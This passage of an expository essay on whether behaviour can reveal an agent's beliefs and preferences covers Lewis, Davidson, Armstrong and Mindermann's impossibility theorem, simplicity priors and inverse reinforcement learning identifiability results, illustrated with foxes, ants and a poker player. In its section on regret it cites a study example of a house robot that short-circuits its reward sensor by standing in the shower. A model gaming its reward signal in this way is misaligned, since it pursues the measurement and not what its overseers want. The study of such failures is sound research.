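Other theorems avoid the ambiguity but require facts about the agent that don't exist or that behaviour doesn't reveal. Leonard Savage's requires preferences about some very strange acts, such as one whose consequence is the same whether a meteorite wipes out humanity or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. No real person, let alone an ant, has a full set of such preferences. James Joyce's version adds facts about which of two things the agent is more confident of, but an interpreter cannot infer these from behaviour. Richard Bradley's uses preferences between conditional statements, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer".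 An interpreter can offer Karla chicken with wine or beef with beer, but no choice of meals will show which conditional she would rather have true.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson stress that these decision theorists were not trying to interpret strangers. They see reason to doubt that a future theorem could succeed, though they do not claim to have proved that none could. The axioms have to be weak enough for every creature with desires to satisfy them, yet strong enough to leave only one interpretation.

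### Two replies

Elliott thinks the objection fails because Lewis never relied on these theorems. Lewis did not claim that choices alone reveal beliefs and desires, or expect Karl to be perfectly consistent. We ordinarily expect people to be rational enough to make sense, with plenty of room for mistakes. Elliott agrees that even an ideally rational agent's preferences need not determine its beliefs and desires.

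Lewis, as Elliott reads him, looks instead at what Karl would do if he had different evidence. Karl may be afraid of clowns even if he never meets one. Part of what makes him afraid is that he would run away if he saw a red nose and silly shoes. An experimenter can sometimes supply such evidence, which is a reason to collect more data, particularly from unusual situations.

It also shows how an experiment can mislead. Suppose Karl is cycling along a path and another cyclist comes towards him in his lane. Karl would most like to change lanes, but if he cannot, he would rather carry on and let the other cyclist go round him than stop. An observer might test this by preventing him from changing lanes. But Karl may then suspect that the other cyclist cannot change lanes either, and stop. The observer would conclude that Karl had preferred stopping to carrying on all along, when the experiment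 had changed what he believed.

The bubble reading is consistent with all the other evidence, so Lewis relied on what Elliott calls the *principles of humanity* to exclude it. These limit which basic desires a creature can have, which hypotheses it can find plausible before it has any evidence, and how contrived the objects of its beliefs and desires can be. The limit on plausibility excludes someone who starts out nearly certain that the world turns strange a few hundred miles away. The limit on contrived desires excludes a man who wants a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks.

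That last rule seems the most likely to hold for other species, because it concerns what a creature wants, whether or not the creature is human. But it is not enough by itself. It does not help with Karla, because snow in London is no more contrived than snow in Copenhagen. It also resembles a preference for simple explanations, which Armstrong and Mindermann proved insufficient. The other limits come from human common sense, and Lewis only sketched them. Elliott's defence may well succeed for Karl, who is human, but it does not supply most of the assumptions needed to interpret lugworms.

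Williams (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, holds that the correct interpretation is the one that makes the agent most rational, where rationality requires justified beliefs and acting on good reasons as well as consistency. Nothing Karl has seen justifies belief in the bubble, so the interpretation that gives him that belief makes him less rational than the ordinary one does, and is therefore incorrect. Williams treats facts about what is justified as basic, in addition to the physical facts.

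Elliott warns that looking for the most rational interpretation can make people out to be more rational than they are, and notes that Lewis gave the same warning. The employees who passed up free retirement money would look more rational if they did not care about money, but they probably did. Hattiangadi has also argued that the proposal still allows more than one interpretation, as Hattiangadi and Stefánsson mention.

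Williams's account of what sense organs represent should work for any animal. What an organ represents depends on its biological function, much as the bending metal strip in a thermostat represents room temperature. An ant's antennae could therefore represent sugar even if the ant is not rational. Interpreting beliefs and desires, though, requires a standard of good reasons, and our theories of good reasons are designed for humans. Williams acknowledges that interpreting an alien would require either an account of alien psychology and alien rationality or a theory of rationality free of human presuppositions, and that we have neither.

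### Is there a fact to find?

When two interpretations fit all the evidence, one of them may be right even though nobody can tell which, or there may be no fact for either to be right about.

Quine held that there is no fact about which translation is correct. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that translation is in the same position as physics, where rival theories can also fit all the data, yet nobody concludes that trees do not exist. Quine replied that adopting a theory of the physical world settles the facts about trees but still does not settle how to translate "gavagai". Since he thought that physical facts were the only facts, he concluded that there was nothing left to discover. Armstrong has a similar view of preferences, which he treats as an interpretation of a system and not a further fact about it.

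Davidson's view was less drastic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same real temperature. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that there is a fact about what Karla believes and wants, and they criticize the theorems for not identifying it.

Lewis accepted some indeterminacy. A compulsive thief may have such confused desires that several interpretations fit him equally well and none fits perfectly. But Lewis refused to believe that two very different accounts of a person's desires could both satisfy every constraint perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. He called this a credo, and it is more a statement of faith than an argument. This belief is easier to share when the subject is human, since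 each of us seems to know by introspection that there is something we want.

The dispute bears on how much an interpreter can learn. If the facts exist, better assumptions might reveal them. If they do not, no amount of intelligence or observation will help, and interpreters can at most agree on a convention.

The lack of a fact about which description of Karla is right can affect what a friend should do for her. It is harmless in the case of temperature, Davidson's comparison, because switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius does not affect whether anyone should wear a coat. But suppose Karla's friend could either arrange the Copenhagen future for certain or take a gamble with a 60% chance of the London future and no change otherwise. On the first description, the gamble is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the certainty is worth 1, so the friend should gamble. On the second, the gamble is worth 0.6 and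 the certainty 0.67, so the friend should not. Offering Karla the gamble would not settle the matter, because her answer would also depend on how likely she thought she was to get the London future.

Lewis suggested that when the best schemes of interpretation conflict, we might credit Karl only with the attitudes that all of them assign to him. According to both descriptions of Karla, she would welcome either future and would like the London one more. A friend who followed this rule could safely arrange whichever future was possible, but would have no basis for deciding whether to gamble.

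## Proofs that behaviour alone does not fix preferences

Lewis gave his interpreter six principles and trusted that they would rule out all but similar accounts of what Karl wants. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an interpreter with no principles can conclude nothing about preferences from behaviour, because every policy is compatible with every reward function.

A small example illustrates their setup. A creature meets only two situations, day and night, and can take only two actions, drink and hide. Its policy, π, is to drink by day and hide by night. The observer already knows π, so further observation would add nothing. A reward function R assigns a number to each of the four combinations of situation and action, and a planner p turns R into one of four possible policies. The observer looks for a decomposition of π into a planner and a reward function, p(R) = π, and hopes that only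 one reward function fits.

### Every reward function fits every policy

For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R, so knowing π rules out no reward function. It does rule out some planners, but only those that cannot produce π from any reward function.

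Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, and its planner hardly plans, since it ignores its input. But planners that respond to wants lead to the same result. Suppose the creature wants to drink at all hours, with drinking worth 1 and hiding worth 0. A planner that picks the best action by day and the worst by night will have it drink by day and hide by night. This describes a creature that is always thirsty but panics in the dark, which is plausible. For any other reward function without ties, the observer can use a planner that picks the best action wherever that matches the policy and the worst wherever it does not.

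Reasoning with probabilities does not solve this problem. To infer the creature's wants from its policy, the observer must know how likely that policy would be given each set of wants, and this depends on how likely each planner is. If the observer treats all planners as equally likely, each of the four policies has a probability of one quarter, whatever the creature wants. Seeing it drink by day and hide by night therefore does not change the odds between any two reward functions.

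More data can resolve some ambiguities. If an agent is perfectly rational, two reward functions may recommend the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another, so an observer can separate them by watching the agent in enough environments. This fails when the planner is unknown, because the agent might depart from rationality in a different way in each environment. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), a machine learning paper, cites the theorem to explain why methods that use only behaviour depend on strong assumptions about how wants lead to actions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that even assuming rationality is not always enough, because choices alone do not determine an agent's patience, rewards and beliefs.

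### Three degenerate decompositions

Armstrong and Mindermann identify three *degenerate* decompositions, which anyone can build mechanically from a policy. For the creature, they look like this.

| What the creature wants | Planner | Drink by day | Hide by day | Drink by night | Hide by night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Follows the policy whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly what it does | Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
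| The opposite of what it does | Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

If the creature wants nothing, it drinks and hides without preferring to, and a keeper can treat it however he likes. If it wants exactly what it does, it never makes a mistake, and he should leave it alone. If it wants the opposite, it hates drinking by day and hiding by night but always picks the worse of its two options, so a kind keeper would fence off the water every morning and block the burrow every evening.

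Most people would say instead that the creature gets thirsty and is afraid of something that hunts at night. This sensible interpretation fits the behaviour only as well as the degenerate ones do.

### How badly a helper can go wrong

*Regret* measures how much worse the keeper's plan does because it relies on a wrong interpretation. It is the highest possible score minus the score of the keeper's plan, with both scores calculated using the creature's true reward function.

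Armstrong and Mindermann took their bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines that receive a faulty reward signal. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. If the robot has no information about how the signal relates to the true reward, it cannot tell whether to stand in the shower or bake cakes. Everitt and colleagues proved that whatever such a robot does, its worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret that any behaviour could produce.

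The proof compares a possible reward function with its mirror image, which gives each day 1 minus its original score. Suppose the keeper looks after the creature for 100 days, and the original function scores each day between 0 and 1, with the best possible plan scoring 100 in total and the worst 0. If the keeper's plan scores 70 under the original function, it scores 30 under the mirror image. The evidence is the same whichever function is true, so the keeper must use the same plan in both cases. His regret is 30 in one case and 70 in the other. The two regrets always add up to 100, so the larger is at least 50. In general, if the best plan scores M and the worst scores m under the original function, the two regrets add up to M − m, so the larger is at least half of that.

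An unknown planner affects the keeper just as an unknown fault in the signal affects the robot. Armstrong and Mindermann submitted a draft to a 2018 machine learning conference, where one reviewer thought it was a small step from one problem to the other and advised them to emphasize their results about simplicity more.

The bound applies only to the worst case. A keeper who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that he has the mirror-image creature has little reason to worry, but he did not get that estimate from watching the creature.

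### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Scientists also find many theories that fit the same data, and they prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann examined whether the same rule would let an interpreter work out preferences from behaviour. They measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object.

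The degenerate decompositions are nearly as short as the shortest possible one. Suppose, for illustration, that the simplest decomposition of a real animal's policy takes a program of 10,000 bits. Applying its planner to its reward function, which produces the policy, might take another 20 bits. Wrapping that policy in a planner that ignores its input, and adding a reward of 0 for everything, might take 30 more. The decomposition in which the animal wants nothing therefore takes at most 10,050 bits. In addition to the policy, the other two degenerate decompositions need only a planner that picks the action with the highest or lowest reward, and a reward function that gives 1 or −1, respectively, for following the policy.

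The sensible decomposition also has an opposite that fits the same behaviour. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with a reward function R what p would do with −R, the same function with every sign reversed. Then −p given −R produces the same policy as p given R. The same behaviour could come from a creature that wants water and safety and makes a few understandable mistakes, or from one that wants thirst and danger but makes exactly the mistakes that keep it watered and safe. Reversing the signs takes very little code, so the two descriptions have nearly the same length.

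How much this proves depends on what "nearly" means. Simplicity is usually turned into probability by halving an explanation's probability for each extra bit. A difference of 10 bits then means odds of about 1,000 to one against the longer explanation, and 50 bits means about a million billion to one. An explanation can therefore be close to the shortest and still be very improbable. The reviewer wanted an upper limit on the difference, but the published version requires only that it be intuitively low. The reversed explanation is more troubling, because a few minus signs should add only a few bits, and Occam's razor gives no reason to favour the sensible version over the reversed one.

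These lengths also depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the program for the sensible decomposition is the single symbol "0" and every other decomposition takes millions of symbols. Lengths in two languages differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them, but that program can be arbitrarily long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing signs are short, and acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. The objection is correct but does not help an interpreter much, because she would have to know which decomposition was sensible before she could design a language that favours it. She would be building her normative assumption into the language.

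Another suggestion is to penalise slow programs as well as long ones. The planner that ignores its input runs the policy only once. The planner that picks the highest reward seems slower, because it would have to run the policy once for every available action to find the one that earns a reward of 1. But Armstrong and Mindermann briefly sketch a proof that the other planners can also run the policy just once if they can read the reward function's code and identify the policy inside it.

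Some people have proposed requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This would exclude all three degenerate decompositions, but not mixtures of them. In one such mixture, the creature wants to drink by day and wants nothing at night, when it hides by reflex.

### The part that is only argued

Nobody has proved that the sensible decomposition, which Armstrong and Mindermann describe as one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is much longer than the degenerate ones. If it were the shortest, a strong preference for simplicity might be enough to identify it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is far from the shortest. They do not define "sensible" formally, because a formal definition would probably solve the problem.

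Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a person must contain an enormous amount of information about bias, since it implies how far the person falls short of the best choice in every situation, whereas in the degenerate accounts the person either never falls short or always does so by the same amount. Sensible accounts also differ between cultures, and even the same people will judge their own values differently if a survey asks its questions in another order. Anyone who writes down a sensible account therefore adds information that was not in the behaviour. Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for inferring wants from behaviour and have not found one, which Armstrong and Mindermann regard as evidence, but not proof, that the problem is difficult.

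A critic on LessWrong pointed out a gap in this reasoning. Human behaviour is very complicated, and every decomposition has to reproduce all of it, so the sensible account could be long and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. Perhaps one part of the brain holds a person's wants and another acts on them imperfectly. The shortest program for the person's behaviour might then work the same way, and the degenerate decompositions would contain that program plus some extra code.

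Armstrong replied that the sensible account specifies both the behaviour and the mistakes in it. It can be about as short as the behaviour alone only if a short rule derives the mistakes from the behaviour, and nobody has found one. The critic thought this assumed the point in dispute. Armstrong's view seems likelier for human brains, which evolution built piecemeal and which may not clearly separate wants from planning. It is less obviously right for an insect with one circuit that tracks thirst and another that starts a search for water. The shortest description of that insect might be close to "it wants water", though the mirror image would still differ in length by only a few bits.

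The reviewer of the draft had a similar worry and called the assumption strong and unjustified. The reviewer still expected the central claim to be true, and raised the paper's score after Armstrong and Mindermann explained their reasons.

The critic also thought the same argument would show that Occam's razor is useless in physics, which few people believe. Physicists divide the history of the universe into starting conditions and laws, and they could choose a degenerate law that just lists everything that happens.

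In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory of physics in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's general relativity predicts. No observation could count against this theory without also counting against Einstein's, but this does no harm, because an engineer would build the same satellite on either theory. With preferences, it matters which account a helper relies on, as it did for the two-button agent H. Someone who drinks coffee every morning may want it, or may wish to drink less but be unable to wake up without it. Someone who has never tried heroin presumably does not want it, but a perverse interpreter could count abstaining as a mistake, on the grounds that the person would want heroin after trying it.

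The comparison with physics is imperfect, because physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances, and a list of actual events is no use for that.

### The information argument

In 2021, Armstrong argued more briefly in *Preferences and biases, the information argument* that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than their behaviour, even if the observer knows their complete policy. Nobody can therefore deduce the preferences and biases from behaviour alone, and normative assumptions have to supply the missing information.

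For example, the drinking creature's policy takes two bits to state, one for what it does by day and one for what it does at night. Because it has only two options, an observer who knows the policy can work out which option it prefers by learning whether each action is a mistake, which takes another two bits. Watching the creature provides only the first two bits, so it may be making no mistakes, a mistake only by day, a mistake only at night, or a mistake both times.

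One reader objected that human behaviour should contain more than enough information to work out what people believe and want, because a description of someone's beliefs and wants is normally a simplification of what the person does. A full record of someone's afternoon would include a great deal that has nothing to do with what she wants, such as every blink and stumble, while "she is thirsty" is only three words. The reply was that "people are always fully rational and do what they want" also explains all human behaviour, and is simpler than any explanation that includes biases.

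The objection somewhat weakens the argument as Armstrong states it, because comparing total amounts of information is misleading. But a year's record of the creature contains far more information than a day's, and both leave the same two bits undetermined. The observer lacks a particular kind of information, and a large amount of another kind does not make up for it.

Armstrong hopes that a few assumptions will be enough. An AI that already understands human concepts might only need to be told to "look through this collection of psychology research and take it as roughly true". When a reader asked whether this would lead to the right assumptions, the reply was that it would not, but that it would come much closer than other approaches and could perhaps be refined. The instruction is short, but it is a strong assumption because it brings in thousands of findings by humans about humans, and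 ants have produced no comparable research about themselves.

### Alice's poker hand

The creature that longs for danger is hard to take seriously. *Figuring out what Alice wants* gives a more believable example of the same problem, in which a poker player calls Bob's bet either because she wants his money or because she is attracted to him.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, three kings and two tens, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the other two tens. The chance of this would be 1 in 990 if his cards were random, but he has been betting very confidently, which suggests that his hand is very strong. Alice might call because she goes by the odds, expects to win and wants the money. She would also call if she took Bob's confidence as a sign that she would lose, and wanted to flatter him with a big win because she is romantically interested in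 him. These two reward functions are exact opposites on this hand, since any outcome that is good for her finances is bad for her romantic chances.

Each later observation that seems to settle the question needs its own assumptions. Suppose in another hand she glimpses Bob's cards, sees that he is going to lose, and calls. This seems to show that she wants money, but only if she believes what she saw, wants the same thing she wanted earlier, and does not think Bob falls in love with people who beat him. Suppose she then ignores his flirting. This counts against love if people generally encourage those they want and she is not just shy. Suppose she then tells her closest friend that she was only ever interested in the money. This is good evidence if people are honest with close friends and know their own feelings.

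Armstrong agrees that an ordinary Alice who wants money and one who wants Bob would behave differently over time. But the theorem guarantees a possible agent who wants Bob yet does exactly what the money-loving Alice does in every situation. The data don't rule out this agent, but people do, because they expect a human in love to behave differently.

More data helps only once those expectations are in place, but then it helps enormously. A single glimpse of Bob's cards can reveal more than a whole evening of ordinary play. Interpreting three observations of Alice took at least half a dozen assumptions, but an observer could reuse most of them for her next hundred actions and for other people. If the hopeful view were true, it would work in practice through this kind of reuse. The difficulty is that another species would start with none of these assumptions about love, flirting and friendship.

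### Looking inside

The theorem concerns an observer who knows only what the agent does. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two programs that Alice might be running, to show what an observer could gain from looking inside the agent. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is more than half. The other estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is less than half. Both call on this hand, but anyone who read the code would say that the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob.

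That reader would be trusting the names in the code, such as "P_win" for the chance of winning. A brain has no such names, so a scientist who found neurons that become active before Alice calls would still have to decide whether they represented her chance of winning, her chance of losing or something else.

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of access to an agent. An observer with black-box access can put the agent in any situation and see what it does. With white-box access, the observer can also see the agent's internal workings, but the parts are not labelled. With structured white-box access, the observer knows which parts are the beliefs, which are the preferences and which choose the actions. An observer who can see everything at one level still needs further assumptions to reach the next.

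Suppose an observer can see that a brain has three connected parts but does not know what they are. She could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" and still have a consistent diagram. She could also treat both parts as channels that pass information along, while the rest of the brain chooses the actions. This again describes a creature that wants nothing, and it is a simpler description because the observer no longer has to specify where one part ends and another begins.

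Armstrong proposes ruling out such labels with assumptions about what beliefs and preferences are like. One is that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, so new information should have less effect on the part of the brain that holds them. This assumption needs care, even though it seems general enough for any species. A meal can change what an animal wants within minutes, while its belief about where to find water may last for years. Other assumptions on Armstrong's list apply mainly to humans, such as that shouting and a red face show anger, or that sudden changes in what people want go with personal crises.

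Armstrong does not know whether a few assumptions of this kind would be enough. Beliefs, preferences and biases may be so entangled that even many examples would not separate them.

One reader doubted that any part of an agent has to correspond to its preferences, since onlookers might work them out from many parts at once. Another was more hopeful and pointed out that a description of an ice hockey match is much simpler if it includes what each team is trying to do. When the teams change ends for the second period, one fact about their goals explains why all the players have started skating the other way. An alien or an AI might therefore find the idea of preferences useful for the same reason humans do. Armstrong thought this was possible and worth investigating by experiment.

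The hockey example is a good reason to expect any intelligent observer to think of teams as having goals. But an alien could still conclude that both teams want to avoid scoring and are very bad at it.

### How people read one another

People often infer one another's wants correctly, so one might suspect that the theorem has left something out. Veedrac, a LessWrong user, suggested that although simplicity may not distinguish a mathematical function from its mirror image, it might still distinguish a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who pursues bad outcomes with perfect incompetence.

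Armstrong replied in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that people find the sensible interpretation simple because they evolved the ability to make it. In effect, human brains use a programming language in which the sensible decomposition is short. An observer without this evolved ability would find the human interpretation complicated. Similarly, Thor's anger once seemed a simpler explanation of lightning than any theory of electricity, although fully describing an angry mind would take far more space than writing out the equations.

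One commenter objected that real people are not programs picked at random from all possible programs, and that they know some of their mental states are pleasant and others painful. The commenter argued that anyone who denied that the commenter preferred a happy life to one of pure agony would be wrong about a fact. The commenter compared preferences to temperature. Someone can design a scale on which hotter things have lower numbers, but that doesn't make it a matter of opinion which of two objects is hotter.

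This is a strong point about people, who can consult their own experience. But to apply it to another species, an interpreter must assume that she can tell which of its states are pleasant and that its members want those states. These are only two assumptions, and neither is obviously false, but they do not come from watching behaviour.

Evolution applies to every species, so an interpreter could assume that animals behave sensibly in the environment where they evolved, and treat their apparent mistakes as the result of being somewhere else. Natural selection is unlikely to produce a creature that tries to be thirsty and fails only by accident. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a version of this idea for humans. They object that it is extremely difficult to carry out, and that it wrongly assumes people's goals are roughly what evolution selects for, when people use contraception, for example.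 The assumption may still be enough to rule out the creature that longs for danger, even if it is too crude to reveal which foods an animal prefers.

Armstrong thinks it is more efficient to extract the assumptions that humans share than to learn each person's wants separately, because knowing how humans interpret one another helps with everybody, not just with Alice. Armstrong also argues that these assumptions are part of what "human values" means, so without them there is nothing definite to learn.

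A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* thought these assumptions were as hard to identify as the wants themselves, and Armstrong conceded the point. The commenter allowed that extracting the assumptions might still save work. But a person's way of reading others can also be mistaken. If Bob thinks Alice wants money, but would change his mind after a week's reflection, a machine that copies his present method will copy his error.

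In reply, Armstrong tried to specify what one should look for in a brain. People imagine situations and mark parts of them as better or worse. Someone might imagine a stranger drowning, for example, and mark helping as better than walking past. Armstrong would treat these marks as the raw material of preferences. The commenter found this usefully specific and thought it was the most promising approach available, but said it still needed assumptions. When Bob imagines what Alice wants, his brain contains a small model of her, including her marks for better and worse, and an interpreter has to know that those marks are not Bob's. The commenter also predicted that most neuroscientists would not expect to be able to do any of this within ten years.

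Armstrong's point about efficiency should hold for other species. If someone found out how crows judge what other crows want, they could use the same method on every crow. But they would first have to recognise those judgements in a crow's brain, and a species whose members never consider one another's wants would not make such judgements.

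## Theorems on which assumptions close the gap

Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem is about an observer who assumes nothing about the planner. Economists and machine learning researchers instead usually assume that an agent looks ahead and is noisily rational, then ask what else they need for its behaviour to determine its preferences. Economists call this work dynamic discrete choice, and computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning. A survey by the economists Pranjal Rawat and John Rust, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compares the two fields and counts how many numbers behaviour leaves undetermined.

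### Counting the unknowns

Suppose a creature can be in any of 10 situations and has 3 possible actions in each. Its policy gives each action a probability. The three probabilities for a situation must add up to 1, so any two of them determine the third. An observer can therefore learn only two independent numbers per situation from the creature's behaviour, or 20 in all. Watching for longer makes the estimates of these 20 numbers more accurate but adds no new ones.

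A full account of why the creature behaves this way contains far more. One number is its *discount factor*, which measures patience. A creature with a discount factor of 0.9 treats a reward of 10 in the next step as worth 9 now. There are 30 rewards, one for each action in each situation. The creature also has beliefs about what its actions lead to. For each of the 30 combinations of situation and action, it gives a probability to each of the 10 situations that might come next. Nine of these determine the tenth, which makes 270 numbers. The total is 1 + 30 + 270 = 301. (Rawat and Rust's own formula gives 321, because it counts all ten probabilities in each set but leaves out one reward per situation.)

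Three assumptions close this gap exactly. The first is that the observer knows the discount factor, which removes one unknown. The second is that the creature's beliefs are accurate, so the observer can find all 270 of them by recording what follows each action. The third is that the observer knows the reward for one action in each situation, which removes another 10. This leaves 20 unknown rewards and 20 numbers to calculate them from.

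There are only three assumptions, but all are strong, because together they have to close a gap of 281 numbers and the creature's behaviour supplies only 20. The assumption about beliefs best supports the hopeful view, since it takes one sentence to state and lets observation supply 270 numbers.

### From choices to wants

To illustrate the calculation, suppose a fox in its den can stay there or walk to a stream, where it can drink or leave. Each episode ends when the fox stays, drinks or leaves. Over many nights, an observer finds that it walks to the stream 85% of the time and, once there, drinks 95% of the time.

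If the fox is noisily rational, the difference in value between two actions equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. At the stream, the logarithm of 95/5 is about 3, so drinking is worth 3 more than leaving. If the observer assumes that leaving has a reward of 0, drinking must have a reward of 3. Being at the stream is then worth about 3.05 to the fox, slightly more than the drink, because passing whims sometimes make leaving the better choice.

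In the den, the logarithm of 85/15 is about 1.74, so walking is worth 1.74 more than staying, including what the walk leads to. With a discount factor of 0.9, reaching the stream is worth 0.9 × 3.05 = 2.74. If staying has a reward of 0, the walk itself must have a reward of 1.74 − 2.74 = −1, which means the fox dislikes walking but does it because it wants the water.

### How safe the assumptions are for another species

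The discount factor affects even whether the fox seems to like walking. The inferred reward for the walk is about 0.2 if the factor is 0.5 instead of 0.9, and 1.74 if the fox cares only about the present. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) cites a 2002 proof by Magnac and Thesmar that choices cannot separate patience from current rewards without some restriction on preferences. Economists often assume a discount factor. They have tried to measure human patience, although their estimates vary widely, but an interpreter of a new species would have little evidence for choosing a figure.

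Accurate beliefs are a reasonable assumption for a creature in familiar surroundings, where it or its ancestors have had time to learn what follows from what. The assumption does not fit the ant that has not smelled the sugar. An observer can instead assume the rewards and infer the beliefs. In a study of professional tennis players that Rawat and Rust describe, Anderson and colleagues (2025) assumed that a server wants only to win the game. They then used the directions of the serves to infer how the server thought each direction affected the chance of winning.

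The known rewards are the hardest assumption to carry over to another species. One known reward for the whole creature would be harmless, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change its choices. But the method needs a known reward in every situation, which tells the observer how the situations compare. Lee and colleagues (2026), whose study the survey also describes, studied readers of serial fiction and set the reward for stopping at 0, a natural choice because readers can always stop. Doing nothing is harder to treat as neutral in animals, because some sharks must keep swimming to breathe, and sitting still is more dangerous for a rabbit in front of a fox than in its burrow.

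The count of 301 also leaves out the equation for noisy rationality, which the observer has to assume. If the fox always walked and always drank, the observer could tell that it preferred these actions but not by how much. The observer infers the strength of these preferences from the 15% of nights when the fox stays in and the 5% of visits when it doesn't drink, so the results depend on whether the equation correctly describes why these exceptions occur.

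Researchers disagree about the reason for these exceptions, even when they use almost the same equation. Economists usually suppose that the fox always does what it most wants, but has whims that the observer can't see. Some computer scientists treat the exceptions as errors, and others suppose that the fox likes variety. A helper would need to know which is right, because a push might help a fox that stays in by mistake but would not help one that stays in on a whim. The usual form of the economists' equation also requires each whim to be independent of the last. Rawat and Rust call this restrictive and say that researchers adopt it to make the calculations manageable. Hunger, for example, lasts, so the observer would have to count it as part of the situation rather than as a whim.

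### A perfect fit with the wrong rewards

If the assumed rewards are wrong, the results will be wrong, and nothing in the fox's behaviour will show it. Suppose that leaving the stream really has a reward of −2, perhaps because the fox feels safe there. Drinking is still worth 3 more than leaving, so its reward is 1, and the same calculation as before gives the walk a reward of 0.8, which means that this fox enjoys the walk.

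Rawat and Rust also give a trivial estimate that fits any noisily rational agent perfectly. The observer takes the reward for each action to be the logarithm of its probability. The fox then likes doing whatever it usually does, and it never has a reason to think ahead because every situation has a value of exactly 0.

| | Walk | Stay | Drink | Leave | Walks now | Walks if the stream is dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
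| Leaving is neutral | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 85% | 27% |
| Leaving is unpleasant | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 85% | 69% |
| Trivial estimate | −0.16 | −1.90 | −0.05 | −3.05 | 85% | 85% |

The last column shows what each account predicts if the stream dries up and the fox knows it, so that walking leads to nothing. The trivial estimate predicts that the fox will walk as often as before, because it predicts the same behaviour whatever the fox's actions lead to. It works only while the consequences of those actions stay the same.

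Working methods can make similar mistakes. The survey describes an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) with a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. One method learned a reward tied to how the ant's body originally worked, and when the researchers disabled two of its legs, the ant could not adapt. Another method tried to separate the immediate reward from its later consequences, and the reward it learned allowed the disabled ant to learn to crawl. The guarantee for the second method holds only if the result of each action is certain and the agent cares about which situation it is in, not about what it does there, so it would not cover a fox that dislikes walking.

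### What a second environment can replace

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that when the observer knows the discount factor, the consequences of each action and the form of the agent's noisy rationality, one number per situation remains free, which is how much being in that situation is worth to the agent. The observer can choose these values arbitrarily, and for each choice exactly one reward function produces the observed policy. For the creature with 10 situations, 10 numbers remain free, which is why the observer needed 10 known rewards.

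They also proved that observation can replace those known rewards. If an agent has the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments, its behaviour in both determines those rewards, except for a constant added to all of them. Observing two agents with the same rewards but different discount factors can also be enough.

The dry stream shows why this works. Suppose the fox now walks 27% of the time. The walk no longer leads to anything, so its own reward must be the logarithm of 27/73, which is about −1. On ordinary nights the whole trip was worth 1.74, so being at the stream must be worth (1.74 + 1)/0.9 = 3.05. Drinking is worth 3 more than leaving, so the stream has that value only if the reward is 3 for drinking and 0 for leaving. The observer can now infer that leaving is neutral instead of assuming it.

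A second environment can also show that an assumption is wrong. In one environment, some reward function fits whatever the creature does. With two, the observer has 40 numbers to explain with the creature's 30 rewards, or 29 once the constant is ignored. The remaining 11 numbers test the model, and a creature that does not fit it will probably fail the test. For example, if the stream is dry on half of all nights and the fox can't tell in advance, it should walk 59% of the time. If it walks 80% of the time, at least one assumption is false, though the observer will not know which.

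However, this method requires the fox to want the same things in both environments, which is the assumption that ruled out the ant whose taste for sugar changed with distance. The fox must also know that the stream is dry. Its beliefs are least likely to be accurate just after its surroundings change, so the experiment replaces one assumption but makes another less likely to hold. The observer could give the fox time to learn, but its tastes might change in the meantime.

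The two environments also have to differ enough. If the stream is dry on only 1% of nights, the fox will behave almost exactly as before, and an error of 0.01 in measuring the value of the trip will change the estimated value of the stream by more than 1. If the stream dries up completely, the same error will change the estimate by about 0.01.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns Cao and colleagues' condition into one that a researcher can easily check on a computer. The researchers tested 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 situations and 5 actions, and all of them met the condition. It also held in a simulated grid of 100 squares where the agent sometimes slips, if the researchers observed the agent at two different rates of slipping.

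But they also proved that some wants stay hidden however many agents and environments the researcher observes. This happens whenever part of the world, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. An agent may greatly prefer sunny days to rainy ones, but if it can't influence the weather, this preference never affects its choices. Likewise, an animal may be miserable all winter, but this can affect its choices only if it can do something to keep warm. An experimenter could get round this by giving the animal some control, such as a lever that turns on a heater, but someone who only watches the animal in the wild can't.

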